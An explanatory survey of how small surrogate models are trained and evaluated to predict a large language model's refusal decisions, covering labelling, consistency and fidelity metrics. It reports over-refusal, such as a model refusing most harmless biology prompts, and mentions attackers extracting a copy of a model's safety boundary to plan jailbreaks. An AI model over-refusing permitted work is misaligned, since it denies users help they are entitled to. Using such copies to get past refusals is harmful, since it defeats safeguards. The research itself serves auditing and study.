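# How faithfully small surrogate models reproduce a large model's refusal boundary

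## The refusal boundary and the small models trained to imitate it

A large language model answers most prompts and refuses some. Developers train models to refuse so that they will not help with crime, abuse or other harm. One way to find out which prompts a model refuses is to send it all of them and read the replies. Another is to train a much smaller model on a sample of the large model's decisions and use it to predict the rest. The small model is called a surrogate, and the large model, or the product around it, is its target.

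A large model can refuse one prompt and answer another that differs by a single word. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) report that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men. Such pairs exist for later models too. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) show a model that declined to list stereotypes about Mexican people but then listed some about French people. A surrogate that detects only "joke about a group of people" will make the same prediction for both prompts in such a pair, so it will get one of them wrong.

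Researchers build some close pairs of prompts deliberately. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that should refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Their paired prompts share a topic and differ only in what the user wants done.

### A probability, and a line at one half

Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the target may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. The refusal probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the share of tries that the target refuses when x is sent many times. The refusal boundary is where p(x) equals one half, and it separates prompts that the target mostly refuses from prompts that it mostly answers. A prompt's margin is its distance from the boundary, and one way to measure it is by how far p(x)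 is from one half.

Estimating p(x) by counting is slow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) drew 25 outputs per prompt and counted a prompt as consistently refused if an automatic grader scored at least 20 of them as refusals. It excluded prompts with mixed results, which made sense for its purpose but removed the prompts nearest the boundary.

Anyone who can read the target's word probabilities can estimate how likely it is to refuse without generating a full answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fixes a list of typical refusal phrases and adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each as its reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses a version that needs even less computation, because it looks only at the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. For Google's Gemma models, the token counted as a refusal is "I". Both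 methods are approximations that miss refusals in unusual wording, and a helpful reply may also begin with "I". The 2024 paper treats generating a full answer and judging it as the most accurate test.

Calling the refusal boundary a "line" is a figure of speech, since prompts are strings of text with no obvious positions in space. Researchers sometimes assign them positions anyway. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reduces the target's internal representations of prompts to a few dimensions and examines where harmful and harmless prompts separate. It looks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, among those harmless prompts that fall close to the line or over it.

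López-Ávila and colleagues write the developer's intended policy as a function that is 1 for prompts the model should refuse and 0 for all others. The trained model's behaviour is a smoother curve between 0 and 1, which can lead it to refuse some harmless prompts. A surrogate should match this curve, including those mistaken refusals. If the target refuses a harmless civics question, a faithful surrogate predicts that refusal. Fidelity is how well the surrogate matches the target, whether or not the target is right. Accuracy is how well the surrogate matches an independent standard of what the target ought to refuse. A surrogate can be high on one measure and low on the other.

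### The target may be more than a model

Companies that sell access to a language model often put other software around it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separates three layers: a classifier that stops a request before or during the reply, the model's own written refusal, and a filter that checks the finished output. Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The classifier stopped 794 of them and the model wrote a refusal to 790, so about half of what a user would call refusals came from something other than the language model. Two of the six models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had no classifier blocks.

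The layers change where the boundary lies. Suppose an input classifier blocks prompt x with probability b, and the model refuses with probability r whatever gets through. Leaving output filters aside, the product's refusal probability is

p(x) = b + (1 − b) · r

With b = 0.3 and r = 0.4 this comes to 0.58, so the product mostly refuses a prompt that the model alone would mostly answer. A surrogate trained on the product's replies learns this combined rate, and its training data doesn't separate the model's refusals from the filter's unless somebody recorded which one acted. The surrogate also goes out of date when the company changes the filter, even if the model stays the same.

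Sometimes developers can tell which part of a system caused a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers, distinguishes classifier interventions, which arrive with a special stop code, from input-validation errors and from refusals that the model writes as ordinary text. A script that reads only the text of the reply could miss the classifier interventions. Google lets users of its Gemini models adjust the safety filter, and Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the filter off and with it set to block only content with a high probability of harm, which are two separate targets for a surrogate to imitate.

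### What the surrogate gets to see

The simplest surrogate takes only the prompt as input. Reuter and Schulze trained several of this kind, the most complex built on BERT, a small Google language model that turns text into a list of numbers for other software to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, did much the same with a newer target, such as a reasoning model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A prompt-only classifier needs no access to the target beyond its replies, but it must predict the target's response from the prompt's words alone, while encoding far less knowledge than the target.

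A different, smaller language model can stand in for a large one without any special training. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used cheap models in place of expensive ones such as GPT-4o, on the theory that language models are similar enough for their decisions to change in similar places. Before using a cheap model, they ran a statistical test on each task and checked, for each input, that both models gave the same prediction. Their tasks were judging the sentiment of sentences, answering multiple-choice questions and giving short factual answers. None involved refusals, so it is only a hypothesis that the idea applies to them, and a doubtful one, because developers choose refusal policies separately for each product.

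Guard models are classifiers that label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, and many have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) compressed one of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Guard-3, into a model with 435 million parameters. The small model predicts what the large guard labels harmful, so it imitates part of a product's refusal boundary when the product uses that guard as a filter. Its predictions may not match what a chatbot without that filter refuses.

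The last kind, a probe, is a simple classifier that takes as input the target's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the target computes as it processes a prompt. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained one to predict whether a model would refuse, and called its output the refusal score. A probe has the large advantage of starting from the target's own processing of the prompt. But somebody has to run the target at least part of the way to get the hidden states, and outsiders cannot do that with a closed model.

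### From prompts to a working surrogate

Reuter and Schulze's project shows the usual order of work.

1. **Collect prompts.** They took 21 from a newspaper article about bias in ChatGPT, made 700 from sentence templates about politicians, and drew 985 questions from Quora, a public question-and-answer site.
2. **Query the target.** They sent each prompt to ChatGPT and stored the reply.
3. **Label the replies.** They read the replies, sorted them into eight types and reduced those to "complied" or "refused". With these hand labels they trained a helper that recognises a refusal from the reply, and it labelled the replies to another 10,000 Quora questions.
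4. **Train the surrogate.** A separate classifier received those 10,000 questions with their labels. It never saw a reply.
5. **Test on held-out prompts.** They compared its predictions with the hand labels on the 985 Quora questions, which they had kept out of its training.

The helper in step 3 has a much easier task than the surrogate in step 4, because refusals tend to contain phrases like "I'm sorry" and "AI language model". But each mistake the helper makes gives the surrogate a training example with the wrong label for whether the target refused.

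The choice of prompts in step 1 matters at least as much. Reuter and Schulze kept their politician templates out of the surrogate's training because eight sentence patterns would have given words like "statue" and "poem" far too much weight. Yin and colleagues took the refusals for their probe from a collection of harmful requests and the normal replies from a collection of everyday chat. A classifier trained on such a set can do well by recognising harmful topics, without learning where refusal begins within a topic.

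Training the surrogate adjusts the score it gives each prompt. In Chen and colleagues' version, BERT turns the prompt into a list of numbers h(x), and a final layer multiplies these by weights w and adds a constant b to get a single score, g(x) = w · h(x) + b. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which Chen and colleagues read as the probability of refusal. A g of 0 becomes 0.5, and a g of 2 becomes about 0.88.

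The surrogate's score s can be read as an estimate of the probability that the target refuses, even though the training labels are only ones and zeros. The cross-entropy penalty used in training is −log s when the target refused and −log(1 − s) when it answered. If the target refuses prompt x with probability p(x), the average penalty is −p(x) log s − (1 − p(x)) log(1 − s), which is smallest when s equals p(x). With unlimited data, a flexible enough surrogate would therefore learn the right probability from single yes-or-no labels. A real surrogate has only a few thousand prompts and must pool those it represents as similar. If it cannot tell two jokes apart, it will give both the same middling score, though the target may consistently refuse one and answer the other.

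To turn a score into a decision, one picks a threshold and predicts a refusal for any score above it. The threshold is usually one half, but it can be adjusted. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made a language model's own refusals adjustable in a similar way. They trained the model to begin each refusal with a special marker and let the user set how probable the marker must be before the model emits it. A higher threshold gives fewer refusals. Someone who uses a surrogate to catch every prompt that the target might refuse would set a low threshold and accept false alarms.

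Knowledge distillation is the general name for training a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. A hard label tells the student only what the teacher decided: refuse, or answer. A soft label passes on the probability, so that the student can learn that one prompt stood at 0.97 and another at 0.55. Lee and colleagues combined the two by making this sum as small as possible:

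(1 − λ) · KL(teacher, student) + λ · cross-entropy(label, student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are the same. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the KL term and the label term. In the original training data, the hard labels came from the dataset, not from the teacher. The KL term therefore rewards fidelity to the teacher, while the label term rewards accuracy on the dataset, and where the two disagree, the combined loss favours a compromise. For a pure surrogate, every label would ideally come from the target model.

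Closed products rarely provide soft labels for refusals. A researcher can approximate them by sending the same prompt several times. Seven refusals in ten tries become a label of 0.7, but this takes ten times as many queries. Reuter and Schulze proposed repeated queries as future work. Building a copy of a model only from its answers to queries is called model extraction. It overlaps with distillation and differs mostly in access, since "extraction" usually implies an outsider who cannot access the model's internals. A refusal surrogate is a narrow case of extraction that copies only the target's yes-or-no decision to refuse.

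### Who builds them, and for what

The most common reason to use a small model is to save money, time or memory. Liu and colleagues consider a user who wants to know which parts of a prompt drive a model's output. A standard method tries about 1,000 altered versions of each prompt, so 50 prompts take 50,000 queries, which came to more than $100 at the GPT-4o prices they used. Chen and colleagues needed refusal probabilities for more prompts than they could practically run through a slow reasoning model, so they ran a sample and used BERT to label the rest. Lee and colleagues wanted a guard for phones, where one with 7 billion parameters does not fit in the memory an app may use. A small guard also reduces the compute needed to test a model before release, since testers call the guard repeatedly, and to retrain the guard when new attacks appear.

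Auditors have another reason to use a surrogate. Developers of closed models seldom publish their refusal policies in detail, so an outsider who suspects bias can only examine the replies. Khorramrouz and Levy, who used no surrogate, needed 32,800 prompts to compare 41 demographic groups across 800 templates. With a trustworthy surrogate, an auditor could scan far more prompts and query the real model about the cases that look odd. An auditor looking for over-refusal could sensibly start with harmless prompts that the surrogate scores near the threshold.

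Attackers can use a copy too. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) tried to extract an approximation of the safety classifier they assume is embedded in an aligned model. Their aim was to assess how well the model withstands jailbreaks, which are inputs altered to get past its refusals.

All of these uses need the surrogate to be right about prompts that nobody has yet sent to the target, but the prompts that matter differ from use to use. A company that screens its own traffic can tolerate a surrogate that fails on topics its customers never raise, but an auditor can't, and most needs the surrogate to be right on close pairs like the two jokes. Suppose a surrogate for the election assistant has learned to predict a refusal for anything political. It will agree with the assistant on propaganda and recipes but fail on every factual question about the vote,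 so its overall score depends on how many of those questions the test contains. Any evaluation of a surrogate should therefore examine which new prompts it decides as the target does. Few researchers have measured this directly for refusals. Much of the evidence comes from related work on extraction, distillation and attacks that transfer between models, often with image classifiers instead of language models.

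## What counts as a refusal and how consistent the target is

Training or testing a surrogate requires a record of which prompts the target refused. Many replies fall between a refusal and an answer, so two careful readers can label them differently. The target may also reply differently when given the same prompt again. Both problems lower the maximum score a surrogate can reach.

### Replies that half refuse

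A flat "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is easy to label. In 2023, Reuter and Schulze found that ChatGPT's replies fell on a continuum from such refusals to full answers, and later researchers have divided that continuum in different ways. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts replies into five types: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. In its "partial compliance", the reply gives general information that nobody could act on and never mentions declining. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Yadav, Ortu and colleagues use "partial refusal" for nearly the opposite, a reply that disowns the request and then complies. They put failures, such as nonsense or a repeat of the user's instructions, in a separate category. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels what a reply does separately from whether it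 openly declines.

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sort refusals into 16 categories and distinguish refusals on policy grounds from those where the model lacks the ability or information to do the task. Someone copying a safety boundary would want to exclude the second kind, but a script that searches replies for "I can't" collects both.

The software around a model also adds borderline cases. Anthropic lets developers automatically retry a refused request on another Claude model. If the first model refuses and the second answers, the right label depends on whether the surrogate is meant to copy the first model or the whole product.

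The usual surrogate requires a yes-or-no label for each reply, so the researcher has to decide where on the continuum a reply becomes a refusal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each, and had a panel of other language models grade the replies. The panel graded 52.8% as full compliance, 15.8% as partial compliance, 1.1% as indirect refusals, 29.1% as direct refusals and 1.3% as unusable. The refusal rate is 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, but 47.3% if partial and unusable replies count too.

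The definition of a refusal can also change which model looks most predictable. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent each model the same request in a fresh conversation. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's was 79.7%. The predictions and replies were the same under both definitions. GPT-5.2 often declines one part of a request and offers to do another, while Llama tends to refuse outright or comply. Gondil measured refusals directly, but each model was predicting its own behaviour. The same labelling choice would arise when testing a separate surrogate for GPT-5.2, and could plausibly change its measured agreement by a similar amount.

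### Safe completions

Replies that fall between full help and refusal became more common by design in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its older model, o3, to judge the user's intent from the prompt, then either help fully or refuse. This made o3 sensitive to wording. The paper gives two prompts for the same technical figures on igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the other, whose wording is slightly more suggestive of a bad purpose.

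The new method scores the reply instead of sorting the prompt. During training, each reply earns a reward

r = h · s

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy, and h, also between 0 and 1, measures how helpful it is. A seriously unsafe reply has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful. A bare refusal has s = 1 but a low h, so it earns little. The model does better if it withholds the dangerous part and gives the user something else of value, such as general guidance or a safer alternative. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the public announcement, calls this "foregoing the comply/refuse binary decision".

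GPT-5's reply to the engineering version of the prompt is hard to label. It apologises, declines to give the figures, points to the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers. Phrase matching would count this as a refusal. Yuan and colleagues instead grade helpfulness from 1, which includes hard refusals, to 4, a complete answer, and a reply with concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal can score a 3. They also trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Among replies to malicious prompts that were graded safe, the safe-completion model's average helpfulness was more than a point higher.

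The yes-or-no boundary partly remains, since OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when the user states a clear intent to do harm. On dual-use prompts, where the same information could be used for good or harm, the target now varies how much it reveals. A yes-or-no surrogate for such a target copies the labeller's cut-off as well as the target's behaviour. Predicting the helpfulness grade would preserve more of the target's behaviour, but the labelling would be harder. Some newer methods avoid this problem. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to leave the refusal boundary unchanged and only make the refusals more constructive.

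### Phrase matching, model judges and people

The easiest way to label replies is to search them for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A language model or guard model can also label each reply. Several research groups have checked both methods against human labels. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled 50 replies to harmful instructions by hand. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 replies that 32 models gave to requests for toxic proteins. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used replies to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of them harmless but alarmingly worded.

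| Replies checked | Phrase matching agrees with people | Model judge agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 68% | 86% | not given |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 90.0% and 94.0% (two judges) | 90.5% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | 96.3% | 89.7–95.3% |

Phrase matching mostly fails by missing refusals. In the test by Yang and colleagues, it recognised every reply that complied but only 9 of the 25 refusals (36%). In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language. It can also fail because of punctuation. OpenAI's o3 uses curly apostrophes, so a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe finds nothing. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) had to correct for this in 134 of o3's replies and none of GPT-4o's, so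 without the correction the same script would have treated the two models differently. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) had the same problem with apostrophes. It also counted any reply under 50 characters as a refusal, which catches curt refusals but would also catch a correct one-word answer.

Phrase matching can still work well when refusals are formulaic. On a sample of 150, Weidener and colleagues found that its yes-or-no labels matched those of their panel of judges 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that phrase matching missed.

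Model judges are better on the whole, but several label too many replies as refusals. Jordan compared the joint verdict of two judges with a human reader's labels and found eight disagreements in 89 replies. In seven of these, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it compliant. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a much larger error with a small judge of 4 billion parameters. Three people read 500 replies that this judge had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. An automatic check, which had matched the human readers closely, then flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 refusals in the dataset as probably mislabelled. A judge that works well on one model's replies may also do worse on another's. Yadav and colleagues compared each of three judges with the majority vote of all three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the majority on 95.4% of one model's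 replies but only 77.5% of another's.

People also disagree, mainly about replies that fall between refusal and compliance. In Khorramrouz and Levy's study, two annotators sorted 500 samples and agreed on 97.2% of the refusals but only 48.6% of the partial refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three automatic judges matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies. The human annotators had split two to one on each of the other five. These disagreements make very high accuracy figures for judges hard to interpret. The 96.3% in the table covers only replies on which the annotators agreed, so it leaves out the hardest cases.

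von Recum and colleagues make the human standard explicit. They count a reply as a refusal when the share of annotators who call it one reaches a chosen threshold. Raising that threshold moves the refusal boundary that a surrogate has to learn, even though the target has not changed.

### The same prompt, sent again

Even with perfect labels, one reply may not show what the target usually does. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how random the choice of words is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable next word. A seed fixes the random draws. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled all 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

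Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. There were three possible labels, so this includes any prompt that the target refused 19 times and partly complied with once. The average share of such prompts over the four models was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when partial replies counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

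Higher temperatures brought more changes, but even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Larsen suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the models. The judge also caused some of the changes. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times for 154 prompts, and the judge labelled the copies inconsistently for nine of them. For Llama this happened with 1 prompt in 643.

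Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found variation at temperature zero, using up to 100 replies to each of about 90 prompts. The study treats each reply as an independent draw with a fixed chance of failure, the same simplification used in p(x) for refusals. The estimates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 replies per prompt. This is consistent with the standard error of p(x), which for a prompt on the boundary is about 0.11 after 20 replies and 0.07 after 50.

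Larsen also measured how often the label of a single reply matched the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, one reply matched the majority of all 20 replies, across four temperatures, 92.5% of the time. At temperature zero, one reply matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, and at temperature one, 90.3%. Anyone who labels a surrogate's training prompts from one reply each should expect about the same share of errors on a similar target. The four models are small, and the prompts are mostly blunt requests for something harmful, so other targets and prompts could give quite different figures.

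Replies varied much more on some topics than on others. For requests involving copyrighted text, the most common label covered on average only 57% of the replies, compared with 99% for self-harm. An auditor interested in copyright would therefore have a much less consistent target to copy than they would expect from the overall figures.

### The agreement ceiling

This variation puts a limit on agreement. Suppose the target refuses a prompt with probability p, and a surrogate's prediction for that prompt is fixed. If the surrogate predicts a refusal, it matches a fresh reply from the target with probability p. If it predicts an answer, it matches with probability 1 − p. The best it can do is to pick the likelier outcome, which matches with probability max(p, 1 − p). The agreement ceiling is the average of this over the test prompts:

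ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

The ceiling is different from the target's agreement with itself. Send the prompt to the target twice. Both replies are refusals with probability p², and both are answers with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over the prompts:

self-agreement = average of p² + (1 − p)²

In a hypothetical test set, the target always refuses or always complies on 80% of the prompts, so its refusal probability p is 0 or 1. On another 15% it refuses nine times in ten, and on the last 5% it refuses half the time.

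| Share of prompts | p | Best fixed prediction matches | Target matches itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | | **96.0%** | **94.8%** |

The ceiling is higher than the target's agreement with itself because a surrogate can give the target's usual decision every time, while the target sometimes departs from it. If the target refuses a prompt with probability p = 0.9, a surrogate that always predicts refusal is wrong 10% of the time, but two replies from the target differ 18% of the time. The gap for a single prompt is largest at p = 0.75, where the best prediction matches 75% of replies and the target matches itself on 62.5%. The gap disappears at p = 0.5, where both figures are 50%, and at p = 0 and p = 1, where both are 100%.

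A surrogate that scores 95% on this test set would agree with the target more often than two of the target's own replies agree with each other, but would still be one point short of the best possible score. Self-agreement is easy to measure, since two replies per prompt are enough, but it is too low to use as the upper limit on a surrogate's score.

The ceiling also depends on how many replies the tester uses to label each prompt. The 96.0% figure assumes one. If the tester instead sends each prompt many times and keeps the majority label, the labels for prompts at p = 0.9 become almost perfectly predictable, and only those for prompts at exactly p = 0.5 remain random. This raises the ceiling in the example to about 97.5%.

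The average share of the majority label in Larsen's data gives a rough estimate of real ceilings. Over the four models, it was 96.8% with partial replies counted as compliance and 97.6% with them counted as refusals. Both figures are probably a little high, because chance variation inflates the majority share. If the target refuses a prompt exactly half the time, for example, the majority label will average about 59% of 20 replies. The figures also leave out the effect of rewording prompts. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) discusses how rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning can turn an answer into a refusal. But the rephrased prompt has its own p(x), and a good surrogate could in principle predict the difference.

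### Label errors in training and in testing

Labelling errors come on top of the target's own variation. Suppose the labeller gets 5% of replies wrong at random. In the example above, the best surrogate predicts the target's actual behaviour 96% of the time. The test confirms its prediction when the surrogate and the labeller are both right or both wrong, so its measured agreement is

0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914

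An ideal surrogate would therefore score 91.4%. Random errors in the training labels do less harm if there is enough data, because they pull the labelled refusal rate towards 50% but not past it.

One-sided labeling errors move the boundary. Suppose a phrase list finds 56% of refusals, about the rate in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, and never mistakes an answer for a refusal. A prompt that the target always refuses would then be labeled a refusal only 56% of the time. A surrogate trained on these labels, with its threshold at one half, would predict a refusal only where the true refusal probability p(x) is above about 0.89. At the 36% that Yang and colleagues measured, even a prompt that the target always refuses would fall below the threshold, so the surrogate would learn never to predict a refusal. These calculations assume that the phrase list misses refusals at random. It probably misses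 far more refusals on some topics than on others, because models word their refusals differently by topic.

Systematic labelling errors are hard to notice when the same judge labels both the training and test replies, because the surrogate can learn the judge's mistakes and get credit for repeating them. With a judge like the one in *The Alignment Veto*, a surrogate might predict refusals for a whole class of prompts that the target answers, and the test would mark those predictions as correct. Measured agreement would then overstate fidelity to the target's real behaviour by an unknown amount. The obvious protection is to have people label at least part of the test set, as Reuter and Schulze did, and to include enough partial refusals in that part to show how the judge treats them.

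## How fidelity is measured

A surrogate meant to predict what a large model will do should be judged by how often it matches the model's actual replies, including its mistaken refusals. Weidener and colleagues sent 12 harmless biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, five times each, and it refused 55 of the 60 times. A surrogate that predicted a refusal for every prompt would match those 55 replies, even though none of the prompts should be refused. One that always predicted an answer would be right about what a model ought to do but would match only 5 replies.

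### What a copy can aim for

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the target is imperfect. They distinguish three goals for someone copying a classifier. Here, T(x) is the target's decision on input x, and S(x) is the copy's.

- Functional equivalence: S(x) = T(x) for every possible input.
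- Fidelity: S(x) = T(x) as often as possible when x comes from a stated distribution of inputs.
- Task accuracy: S(x) = y as often as possible, where y is the correct answer.

A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any set of inputs, but it is the hardest kind to make. Jagielski and colleagues show that even checking whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general (no fast method is known), even with access to both sets of weights. If the target sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, an equivalent copy would need to have the same refusal probability p(x) as the target on every possible prompt.

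In practice, a claim about a refusal surrogate is a claim about its fidelity on some distribution of inputs, and it is hard to interpret unless that distribution is specified. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to build adversarial examples should care about fidelity on altered inputs, where the target's mistakes may matter more than its ordinary behaviour.

Measured fidelity can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) scored each copy by test error and uniform error. Test error is the share of ordinary held-out examples on which the copy and target disagree. Uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values, including combinations that no real example would show. When the target was a small neural network trained on census records,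 a copy made with 1,112 queries matched it on 98.17% of the test examples but only 94.32% of the uniform inputs, so uniform error was about three times test error. After 11,125 queries, both match rates were above 99.9%. They add in a footnote that a copy can predict the true labels better than the target does and still have a large test error, since test error compares the copy only with the target.

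Uniform sampling makes little sense for prompts because a random string of words is nearly always gibberish. The closest practical equivalent is probably to add a second test set from a source not used in training and report the scores on both sets.

### Counting matches

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the target refuses 100 of them. (Assume for simplicity that its decision is always the same for a given prompt, so the agreement ceiling is 100%.) A surrogate that never predicts a refusal is useless, but it agrees with the target on 900 prompts, or 90%. A fairly good surrogate predicts 70 of the 100 refusals and raises 30 false alarms, which are predicted refusals for prompts that the target answers. It disagrees with the target on 60 prompts, so its agreement is 94%, only four points higher than that of the useless surrogate.

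Other measures separate them better. Precision is the share of predicted refusals that the target really does refuse, here 70 out of 100. Recall is the share of the target's refusals that the surrogate predicts, also 70 out of 100. F1 combines them in one number, which here comes to 0.70:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Cohen's kappa asks how far the agreement exceeds what two unrelated models would reach by chance if they refused at the same rates:

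kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the target refuses a share t of the prompts and the surrogate a share u, the expected agreement is t·u + (1 − t)(1 − u). For the better surrogate, both shares are 0.1, so the expected agreement is 0.82 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. For the surrogate that never refuses, the expected and observed agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

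The table adds two more surrogates. One is the better surrogate with a lower threshold. The other refuses 100 prompts, all of which the target answers.

| Surrogate | Refusals caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard threshold | 70 | 30 | 94.0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
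| Low threshold | 88 | 107 | 88.1% | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Refuses the wrong prompts | 0 | 100 | 80.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

The low-threshold surrogate agrees with the target less often than the one that never refuses, but it predicts 88 of the target's refusals, so it is more useful to someone who wants advance warning of them. The surrogate in the last row refuses exactly as often as the target, but never on the same prompts. Comparing overall refusal rates, as many published benchmarks do, would make it look like a perfect match.

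Real models show a milder version of this. *FalseReject* (2025), a study of over-refusal, compared the refusals of several models prompt by prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused, so Claude refused about seven prompts for every eight that GPT-4.5 refused. Although their refusal rates were close, Claude did not refuse a third of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. Treated as a surrogate for GPT-4.5, though not trained as one, Claude has a recall of 0.67, a precision of 0.77 and an F1 of about 0.72, slightly better than the 0.70 in the example.

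F1 leaves out prompts that both models answer, and its value depends on which decision is being detected. If the researcher treats answers rather than refusals as the decision to detect, F1 is 0.97 for the standard-threshold surrogate and 0.95 for the one that never refuses. Precision, F1 and kappa also change with the mix of prompts. Suppose the standard-threshold surrogate is tested on ordinary traffic, where the target refuses only 10 prompts in 1,000, and it still catches 70% of refusals and raises false alarms on one answered prompt in 30. It then catches 7 refusals and raises 33 false alarms. Agreement rises to 96.4%, while precision falls to 0.18, F1 to 0.28 and kappa to 0.27, even though the surrogate is unchanged. A reader who has all four counts (refusals caught, refusals missed, false alarms and shared answers) can calculate any of these measures and estimate them for a different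 mix.

### Probabilities and thresholds

Counting matches also discards how close each decision was. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that carries over easily to refusals. If the target refuses a prompt with probability 0.49 and the surrogate's score is 0.51, their decisions differ although the numbers are almost the same. If the target's probability is instead 0.99, their decisions match, although the surrogate scores a nearly certain refusal as a toss-up.

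The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some developers use as a training penalty, can also serve as a test. For a prompt that the target refuses with probability p and to which the surrogate gives the score s, it is

KL = p · log(p / s) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − s))

With natural logarithms, KL is 0.0008 for the pair 0.49 and 0.51, and 0.62 for the pair 0.99 and 0.51. KL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. If the target always refuses a prompt and the surrogate's score is 0.001, the KL for that prompt is 6.9. A reader therefore cannot tell from an average KL whether a surrogate is slightly off everywhere or badly wrong in a few places. Tramèr and colleagues compare probabilities by total variation distance. For a choice between refusing and answering, this distance is the absolute difference between p and s, so it cannot exceed 1.

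Both distances require p for every test prompt, and estimating p for a closed product takes many replies per prompt. Ranking surrogates takes only one yes-or-no reply per prompt. The average cross-entropy penalty on these replies equals, in expectation, the average KL plus an amount that depends only on how random the target is. That amount is the same for every surrogate, so the one with the lowest penalty on a large test also has the lowest KL. However, finding the penalty a perfect surrogate would receive requires measuring the target's randomness.

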